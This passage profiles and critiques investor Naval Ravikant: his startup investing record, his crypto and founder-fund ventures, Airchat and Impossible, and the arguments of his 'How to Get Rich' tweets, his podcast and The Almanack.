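A count of the unicorns Ravikant backed leaves out the price he paid for his shares. A company that rises from $4 million to $1 billion returns up to 250 times an investor's money, while one that starts at $100 million returns at most ten times. Valuations can also fall before investors sell. Wish, an online marketplace that Ravikant backed, went public in 2020 at a value of about $14 billion and sold its shopping business for $173 million in 2024. A less famous company may return more. 20VC's *AngelList's Naval Ravikant on Why Seed Is Not About Picking Winners* (2017) lists OpenDNS among his deals.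 Cisco bought that internet security company for $635 million in cash.

To calculate Ravikant's return, an outsider would need the date, size and proceeds of every investment, including the failures, and he has not published these figures. The dates matter because tripling money in five years is a gain of about 25% a year, while tripling it in 12 years is a gain of less than 10%. His syndicate's page, AngelList's *Invest with Naval Ravikant*, shows that 669 people have invested with him and that a typical investment is $433,000, but it gives no returns. It lists Twitter and Uber among the investments, although he first backed both years before syndicates existed.

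The Hit Forge is a partial exception, because it was small and held shares in Uber. At Uber's 2014 valuation, $10,000 invested in its first round would have been worth about $20 million, as much as the whole fund. If The Hit Forge invested in that round and kept its shares, it almost certainly did very well, whatever happened to its other companies. This does not show how Ravikant did on the hundreds of investments he made elsewhere.

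It is also hard to tell how much of his success came from judgement. In 2011 he said he looked for a great team, a huge market and an unfair advantage, such as a new way to reach customers or technology that competitors would struggle to copy. He decided to invest in the games company Heyzap after exchanging instant messages with one founder for 20 minutes, but he already knew and trusted the other.

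Eight years later, Ravikant reviewed his successful investments and found no pattern in what he had thought of the founders, valuations or industries. That does not prove that his tests were useless, since he would also have had to check whether his failed investments had passed them. But he had told The Next Web that every company he backed seemed like a great idea at the time, which suggests that many of the failures had passed.

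Ravikant gives much of the credit to access. He told Kohli that the best deals come through an investor's network, and that treating seed investing as a full-time job can hurt returns. This is a reasonable explanation of his own record, since he knew many founders before he started investing and met many more through AngelList. Other investors cannot easily copy this network, and it is uncertain how much it will help him at USVC, which invests at later stages as well as early ones.

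### MetaStable, CoinList and Spearhead

In 2014 Ravikant co-founded MetaStable Capital, a hedge fund that invested in cryptocurrencies. MetaStable could value much of what it owned at market prices because the main cryptocurrencies trade around the clock, whereas a startup's shares may not change hands for years.

MetaStable had $69 million in assets, according to a June 2017 regulatory filing. Its investors included the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. The total combined investment gains with money that investors had added, so it doesn't measure performance. Bitcoin's price had more than doubled since January. Dragonfly Capital, another cryptocurrency investor, acquired MetaStable in 2022, according to the online biography.

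CoinList, which Ravikant also co-founded, applied AngelList's approach to token sales. A token is a digital unit that people can hold and transfer on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. In 2017 many projects raised money by selling tokens to anyone online, often before they had built anything. US regulators regarded many of these tokens as securities, so the sellers risked breaking the same laws that restrict private share offerings. CoinList offered projects a way to sell tokens within those laws, which meant checking buyers' identities and legal eligibility.

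Spearhead, which began in 2017, gives startup founders money to invest as angels. Founders often hear early about promising companies from friends and former colleagues, but may have little cash because most of their wealth is in their own companies' shares. Spearhead chooses founders with good networks, teaches them to invest and lets them decide which startups to back. Ravikant argued that founders like taking money from other founders, who have been through the same difficulties.

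The third group had 15 founders and $100 million in funding. Each founder initially received $1 million, so most of the money was presumably for later investments. Spearhead's founders have backed the brain-implant company Neuralink, the home-buying company Opendoor and Rippling, which makes payroll and personnel software. Ravikant chose the founders who picked these companies, so the investments are only indirect evidence of his own ability to pick startups.

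### Airchat

After stepping down as AngelList's chief executive, Ravikant launched the voice-based social network Airchat in 2023 with Brian Norgard, a former executive at the dating app Tinder. Users recorded their posts and replies, and the app transcribed them so that others could read or listen to them.

Voice messages are quick to record but slow to skim, a problem Airchat addressed with transcripts. Users could hear one another's tone without having to be online at the same time, as they would for a phone call or a live audio chat. Airchat relaunched in 2024 with a redesigned app.

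### Impossible

Ravikant's current company is called Impossible. In *A Motorcycle for the Mind*, a February 2026 episode of his podcast, he said the name refers to the difficulty of the project, but he did not say what the company was making. He said he had not been satisfied as an investor and did not want to be only a commentator, because people who talk without building anything never get harsh feedback from markets or nature.

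He said more about how the company works in *'Nothing Ever Happens' Is Over*, an episode from May 2026. Almost everyone reports to his co-founder, the chief executive, who keeps track of the whole project. The staff include hardware, software and AI specialists. They do not use Slack or any project management software, and they text or talk in person when they need something from a colleague.

Ravikant compared this to a computer network in which every machine connects directly to every other. Such a network becomes hard to manage as it grows. A company of 15 people has 105 possible pairs of colleagues, while a company of 150 has 11,175. Large companies limit the number of conversations by adding layers of managers, which Ravikant dislikes because he thinks it leads to office politics. He accepted that a large company needs a hierarchy, but said Impossible was still small enough to do without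 one.

AI tools also help the specialists work together. Ravikant estimated that each group can now do 20% to 30% of the others' work. For example, a hardware engineer can write enough software to get a new device running without waiting for a programmer. Employees can also ask an AI tool to summarise a colleague's code or work out from the code who is likely to know most about a problem.

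## How to Get Rich, the podcast and the Almanack

Until about 2013, Ravikant spoke in public almost entirely about startups and investing. When he began talking about philosophy and psychology a year or two later, people in the industry privately warned him that he was ending his career. He recalled this in *How to Get Rich* (2019), a collection of episodes from his podcast, Naval.

Ravikant's long interviews introduced his new subjects to people who had never raised money for a startup. Tim Ferriss interviewed him on his podcast in August 2015 and introduced him as the person Ferriss called most often for startup advice. In February 2016, the website Killing Buddha published interviews with him on suffering and happiness under the heading "Chief Executive Philosopher". Shane Parrish called his interview with Ravikant for The Knowledge Project "The Angel Philosopher". Joe Rogan talked to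 Ravikant for more than two hours in June 2019. All these interviews are in the source list on Navalmanack, the website of a book compiled from Ravikant's words.

On 31 May 2018 Ravikant posted a series of tweets headed "How to Get Rich (without getting lucky)". By 6 July 2026 the first tweet had 273,000 likes and 79,000 reposts, according to SuperX's *Best Naval Tweets* (2026), a snapshot from a company that sells tools for X users. None of his 2026 posts in the snapshot had more than 53,000 likes. The investor Howard Lindzon reprinted some of his favourite tweets from the series in *How to Get Rich (Without Getting Lucky)* and told any readers who were already rich to pass the advice on to their children.

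Ravikant and Nivi later spent more than three and a half hours explaining the tweets on the podcast. Ravikant said "How to Create Wealth" would have been a more accurate title, but "How to Get Rich" was catchier.

### Wealth, money and status

Ravikant defines wealth as assets that earn while their owner sleeps, such as a business, a program that serves customers overnight or a house rented to tenants. Money is how people transfer wealth, and he compares it to an IOU from society for something useful a person has done. Status is a person's rank in the social hierarchy. He recommends seeking wealth because it buys freedom, by which he means not having to be somewhere at a set time doing something unwelcome.

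Status is zero-sum, because someone ranked third can move up only if someone else moves down. Wealth can grow for everyone, since building one house doesn't stop anyone from building another. Ravikant concludes that everyone can be rich. He would rather be poor in a rich country today than rich in Louis XIV's France, where nobody had antibiotics or electricity.

But this comparison is about living standards, while Ravikant defines wealth as owning things that earn money while their owners sleep. Someone with antibiotics and a smartphone may own nothing of that kind. Technology can make everyone better off without freeing everyone from work, because somebody still has to staff the hospital. Ravikant guesses that if everyone knew as much as a good engineer, within 20 years people would have built machines to do all the necessary work, including robotic nurses. Even if he is right, it doesn't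 follow that everyone could take his advice now.

Ravikant defends only what he calls ethical wealth creation, which excludes monopolies, political favours and businesses that leave others to deal with their pollution. But he also recommends businesses with network effects, in which each new user makes the product more valuable to existing users, and says that these effects make many of Silicon Valley's winners natural monopolies. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless he objects only to monopolies that depend on political protection.

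Ravikant thinks many critics of wealth are competing for status. He says journalists who attack the rich raise their own standing by presenting themselves as speaking for the people. Some probably do, but that doesn't affect whether their criticism is correct.

### Equity, specific knowledge and accountability

Ravikant next argues that people do not get rich by renting out their time. Salaried workers earn nothing while they sleep, and their employers pay only as much as they must to fill the job. He says people who want financial freedom must own equity, a share in a business. Shareholders receive whatever is left after the company has paid its workers and lenders. Often nothing is left, but there is no upper limit on what they can receive.

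People can also buy equity with savings from a salary. Someone who invests $500 a month and earns 5% a year above inflation will have about $416,000 after 30 years. Ravikant accepts that frugal people may be able to retire early this way, but he is interested in making much more than a salary allows.

Ravikant says this takes specific knowledge, his name for skill that grows out of a person's interests and that standard training cannot teach. If a class can teach a skill, employers can find plenty of people who have it, which holds down wages. Specific knowledge comes from curiosity or from working beside an expert, and using it feels like play. Ravikant wanted to be an astrophysicist, but when he was 15 or 16 his mother told him he would go into business. She had noticed that he was always criticising how the local pizza parlour sold its slices.

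The claim about training is too broad. Surgeons learn their work in formal programmes yet earn a great deal, because few people can complete the training and the law bars everyone else from practising. Ravikant would say that surgeons still sell their hours, which is true, but then their income is limited by a lack of equity rather than by how they learned their skills.

Specific knowledge can also be an unusual combination of ordinary skills. Nivi mentioned the cartoonist Scott Adams's advice to get into the top quarter at three or more things. If three skills are unrelated, about one person in 64 is in the top quarter of all three, and one in 8,000 is in the top 5% of all three. Ravikant especially recommends learning both to build a product and to sell it. He warns against choosing skills too deliberately, since people rarely go deep into a subject they picked for the money. A rare combination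 is also worthless if nobody wants it, and he gives the example of the world's best unicycling juggler.

Accountability means taking business risks under one's own name. People who do this get the credit for successes, which makes others more willing to give them money, responsibility and equity, but they also take the blame in public for failures. Ravikant thinks most people exaggerate this risk, because bankruptcy can clear their debts and investors generally forgive an honest failure.

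Ravikant admits he knows Silicon Valley best, where a failed business does unusually little harm to people with good contacts. Someone supporting a family on one income has more to lose from the same failure and may not be able to afford a second attempt.

### Leverage and judgment

Leverage multiplies the effect of a person's decisions. Labor and capital are forms of leverage that need permission, because workers have to agree to follow an employer and investors have to agree to hand over their money. Ravikant calls code and media "permissionless" because anyone can write software, publish an essay or record a podcast without such agreement. Extra copies also cost almost nothing.

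They still have some gatekeepers. Apple decides which apps to allow in its store, and YouTube can remove a video. Ravikant concedes that Apple's system is somewhat closed, but points out that developers keep writing for it because it reaches so many customers. Competition is a more serious problem, because a programmer's rivals can also publish apps without anyone's permission.

Ravikant disagrees with people who say his advice applies only to technology companies. He uses the property business to show how accountability and leverage can increase together:

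| Role | Main risk | Leverage | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building labourer | Losing the job | Tools | Hourly wage |
| General contractor | The job costs more than the agreed price | Tools and workers | Price minus costs |
| Property developer | The finished building sells at a loss | Workers and capital | Profit on the sale |
| Founder of a property website | The company fails | Workers, capital and code | Rise in the value of the shares |

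In Ravikant's example, a contractor who charges $100,000 for a job that costs $70,000 keeps $30,000, but has to cover any loss if the costs run over. A founder who adds software could make hundreds of millions of dollars. The example shows that his principles apply outside software, although the largest rewards still depend on it.

Judgment, the last of these skills, is the ability to foresee the long-term consequences of a decision and act accordingly. Ravikant thinks it matters most once a person has leverage, because leverage increases the effect of every decision. He says that with 1,000 times leverage, someone who is right 90% of the time will earn hundreds of times more than someone who is right 80% of the time.

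Leverage alone would not produce such a large gap. Suppose each right decision gains $1 and each wrong one loses $1. Over ten decisions, the first person makes $8 and the second makes $6. With 1,000 times leverage, they make $8,000 and $6,000, so the first person still earns only a third more. Compounding could widen the gap. If both people staked a tenth of their capital on each decision, the first would typically be 100 times richer than the second after about 230 decisions. The gap could also come from a market in which the best competitor takes nearly all the business.

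Ravikant thinks the choice of work and colleagues matters more than effort, but says that anyone who wants to be wealthy must also work as hard as they can. On Twitter, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson had compared the demand for long hours to slave-driving, while the investor Keith Rabois said that all the great founders had worked extremely hard. Ravikant thought they were talking about different people. Hansson meant employees and owners of businesses that leave time for the rest of life, and Rabois meant founders trying to build companies worth billions. If so, Hansson's advice suits far more people.

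### A nurse, a programmer and a founder

Ravikant is right that a salaried nurse will not get rich from wages. The nurse does work that society needs and is accountable for mistakes, but does not own the hospital. Nursing pays less than successful software because a nurse can care for only a few patients at a time, while software can serve millions of people. The difference in pay has nothing to do with how valuable the nurse's work is.

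The nurse could start a staffing agency, invent a medical device or sell an online course. Any of these might be useful, but if every nurse did the same, nobody would look after patients. Ravikant does not tell everyone to resign, and suggests that people with jobs and families apply his ideas to weekend projects or look for roles with more responsibility where they already work.

Some of Ravikant's advice could leave a nurse worse off. He tells people to value their time at an hourly rate that seems absurdly high, and to pay someone else to do any task that can be hired out for less than that rate. He used $5,000 an hour before he had much money. A nurse who earns $40 an hour and pays someone $45 an hour to run errands loses $5 an hour, even if the hospital always has extra shifts to fill the time saved.

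The advice is a much better fit for a programmer who sells an app. Suppose the programmer spends 1,000 hours writing an app that sells for $10. Before fees and taxes, the programmer earns $2 an hour if 200 people buy it and $1,000 an hour if 100,000 people do. Ravikant acknowledges this uncertainty, saying that 1,000 hours of work in a creative business may have no effect at all. His principles explain why a successful app can make so much money, but they are much less useful for predicting which app will succeed.

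A startup founder can follow all of Ravikant's advice and still end up with worthless shares, as he did at Epinions because of the investors' liquidation preference. His explanation of equity on the podcast does not mention such preferences.

To avoid this, Ravikant advises choosing partners with intelligence, energy and integrity, in an industry where people will deal with one another for decades. He compares such an industry to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Each player can punish cheating in the next round, which gives both a reason to be honest. Ravikant admits that a single deal in Silicon Valley can be large enough to make betrayal worthwhile.

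### Luck and starting position

Ravikant says he wants to be wealthy in 999 out of 1,000 parallel universes, so that his wealth depends as little as possible on chance. He distinguishes four kinds of luck, which he took from a book that Marc Andreessen discussed in a blog post. The first, blind luck, is outside a person's control. The second comes from being so active that opportunities turn up, and the third from knowing a field well enough to notice them. The fourth comes from building such an unusual reputation that other people bring their opportunities to the person who has it.

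His example of the fourth kind of luck is the world's best deep-sea diver. Somebody else finds a sunken treasure ship by chance but cannot reach it, and has to offer the diver a share. Ravikant says the diver's share is not luck. Skill and an earned reputation made the diver more likely to benefit from such a find, but the diver would still have received nothing if nobody had found the ship.

He also points out that an entrepreneur can try every few years and needs to be right only once. Suppose a founder starts a company every four years for 40 years, and each has a one in ten chance of making the founder rich. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. To get rich in 999 out of 1,000 lives, the founder would need about a 50% chance with each company. Ravikant's claim is more plausible if being rich means having enough money to stop working for other people, as he often describes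 it, than if it means having a large fortune.

Another difficulty is survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only people who succeeded. Many failed founders may have followed the same principles. Nivi raised this problem, saying that if enough people take part in a random process, every possible result will happen to someone. Ravikant agreed that chance plays a large part in individual stories. He said that successful people who give advice often just read out their winning lottery numbers, and that he and Nivi had kept their principles general to avoid this.

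General principles can have the same bias if they come only from successful people. Ravikant gave somewhat better evidence when he said that almost all the people he had considered brilliant and hardworking 20 years earlier were now successful, because he had judged them before he knew how they would do. But he was relying on memory, and many of them presumably worked in technology during a long boom.

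Ravikant says that anybody can do what he did because he started as a poor child in India, though he immediately adds that he was healthy and had an education. That education included a selective New York high school and Dartmouth, which many poor children have no chance of attending. His career is good evidence that a person can rise from poverty to wealth, but it gives little indication of how many people could do so by following his advice.

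Some people feel it is unfair to use opportunities that others lack. Ravikant tells them to make the most of those opportunities, then use what they gain to fix whatever they think is wrong with the world.

### Happiness and desire

In the last tweet of the series, Ravikant warns readers that when they finally become wealthy, they will realise it was not what they were looking for. He says that money solves money problems but leaves people much as they were, and that he knows many rich people who are unhealthy or unhappy. In his favourite tweet, he writes that a fit body, a calm mind and a house full of love "cannot be bought—they must be earned".

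Ravikant regards happiness as a skill that people can learn, and much of his advice concerns desire. He has described a desire as a contract to be unhappy until you get what you want. Wanting something means finding the present inadequate, and once people get it they usually want something else, so he recommends having fewer desires and choosing them carefully. In June 2026 he wrote that "If you don't want this moment, then you will never be happy", a post that SuperX lists among his most popular.

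Ravikant credits Buddhism with the idea that desire is suffering, and says that reading philosophy makes people more stoic. *The Almanack of Naval Ravikant*, the book compiled from his words, has sections on meditation and what he calls "Rational Buddhism". Its sources on happiness and desire include the Killing Buddha interviews of 2016 and a 2019 appearance on the podcast Spartan Up!

Readers can easily try Ravikant's methods, but his evidence is mostly his own experience, which cannot show how much of happiness is learnable. Someone who is grieving or in constant pain may have no unreasonable desires to give up.

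There is also some tension with his advice on wealth. He says that people who want to get rich must put it before everything else, which requires a very strong desire. He also says that envy motivated him as a teenager, when he worked for a caterer and had to serve food to his classmates at a party. When people point out contradictions like this, he answers that philosophy is not mathematics and that each saying belongs in its context. That is a reasonable defence, but readers still have to work out which saying applies to them. Perhaps the most useful way to combine the two kinds of advice is to want one difficult thing at a time and accept the rest of life as it is.

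### The Almanack

Eric Jorgenson compiled *The Almanack of Naval Ravikant* (2020) in his spare time, with Ravikant's permission. He took passages from Ravikant's tweets, talks and interview transcripts and arranged them by subject. The source list on Navalmanack has about 80 numbered entries. They go back to blog posts from 2005 and include material that Ravikant supplied for the book in 2019. Ferriss wrote the foreword.

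Jorgenson warns that everything in the book is out of context. Ravikant gave many of these answers years apart and to different questions, so putting them side by side may make his thinking look more systematic than it was.

According to a bookseller's description of Jorgenson's *The Almanack of Naval Ravikant* (2025), Ravikant earns nothing from the book, and readers can download it free as a PDF or e-book. The income from printed copies presumably goes to Jorgenson and the publishers.

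Ravikant does not sell advertising on his podcast either. He says charging people to learn how to get rich would destroy his credibility, and they should trust only advisers who made their money elsewhere. He still benefits from his audience, because a large following is useful to anyone who raises money for investment funds. He describes the podcast as a way of turning himself into a product.

Eric Jorgenson's *The Almanack of Naval Ravikant* has sold more than two million copies, according to its page at Scribe Media, a publishing company that Jorgenson runs. TBPN Digest's *Eric Jorgenson on 'The Book of Elon' and the Naval Almanack* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, gives two million physical copies and five million digital ones, in 40 languages. Both sources' figures seem to come from Jorgenson. Since the e-book is free, many of the digital copies were probably downloads rather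 than sales.

Authors Equity published a new hardcover in autumn 2025. A library supplier lists it as *The Almanack of Naval Ravikant (2nd Edition)* (2025), with 256 pages, and does not describe it as expanded.

### The podcast in 2025 and 2026

Nivi is still the podcast's regular co-host. He usually picks some of Ravikant's recent tweets and asks him to explain them, much as they did with the 2018 series. Ravikant finds scheduled recordings in front of a large microphone stilted. For the February 2026 episode of Naval, the two recorded from different places for the first time, and Nivi walked around town as he talked.

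Ravikant has also recorded episodes with Brett Hall, an Australian science communicator, about the ideas of the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from explaining what it is meant to. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation of the seasons because it also predicts that the two hemispheres have summer at opposite times of year. A myth that attributes the seasons to a goddess's sadness is a bad explanation because any other god could replace her.

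Ravikant applies the same test to products. On his podcast, Naval, he used the example of SpaceX's Raptor rocket engine. Early versions had many parts whose size or material the engineers could have changed, while the latest has far fewer such parts. He also discusses Deutsch's definition of wealth as the set of physical changes that a person or society can bring about. Deutsch's definition fits Ravikant's comparison with Louis XIV better than Ravikant's own does, because under Deutsch's, a society that can cure an infection is wealthier regardless of who owns the drug companies.

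In 2025 Ravikant and Nivi discussed Elon Musk, reading and learning by doing. In 2026 they turned to programming with AI, especially "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI tool writes it. By July, more than a third of the 50 posts in SuperX's list were about AI and software. Ravikant advised listeners not to spend time learning special ways to phrase their requests, because the tools were adapting to people faster than people could adapt to them. He also repeated his 2018 advice to keep redefining your work until you are the best in the world at it.
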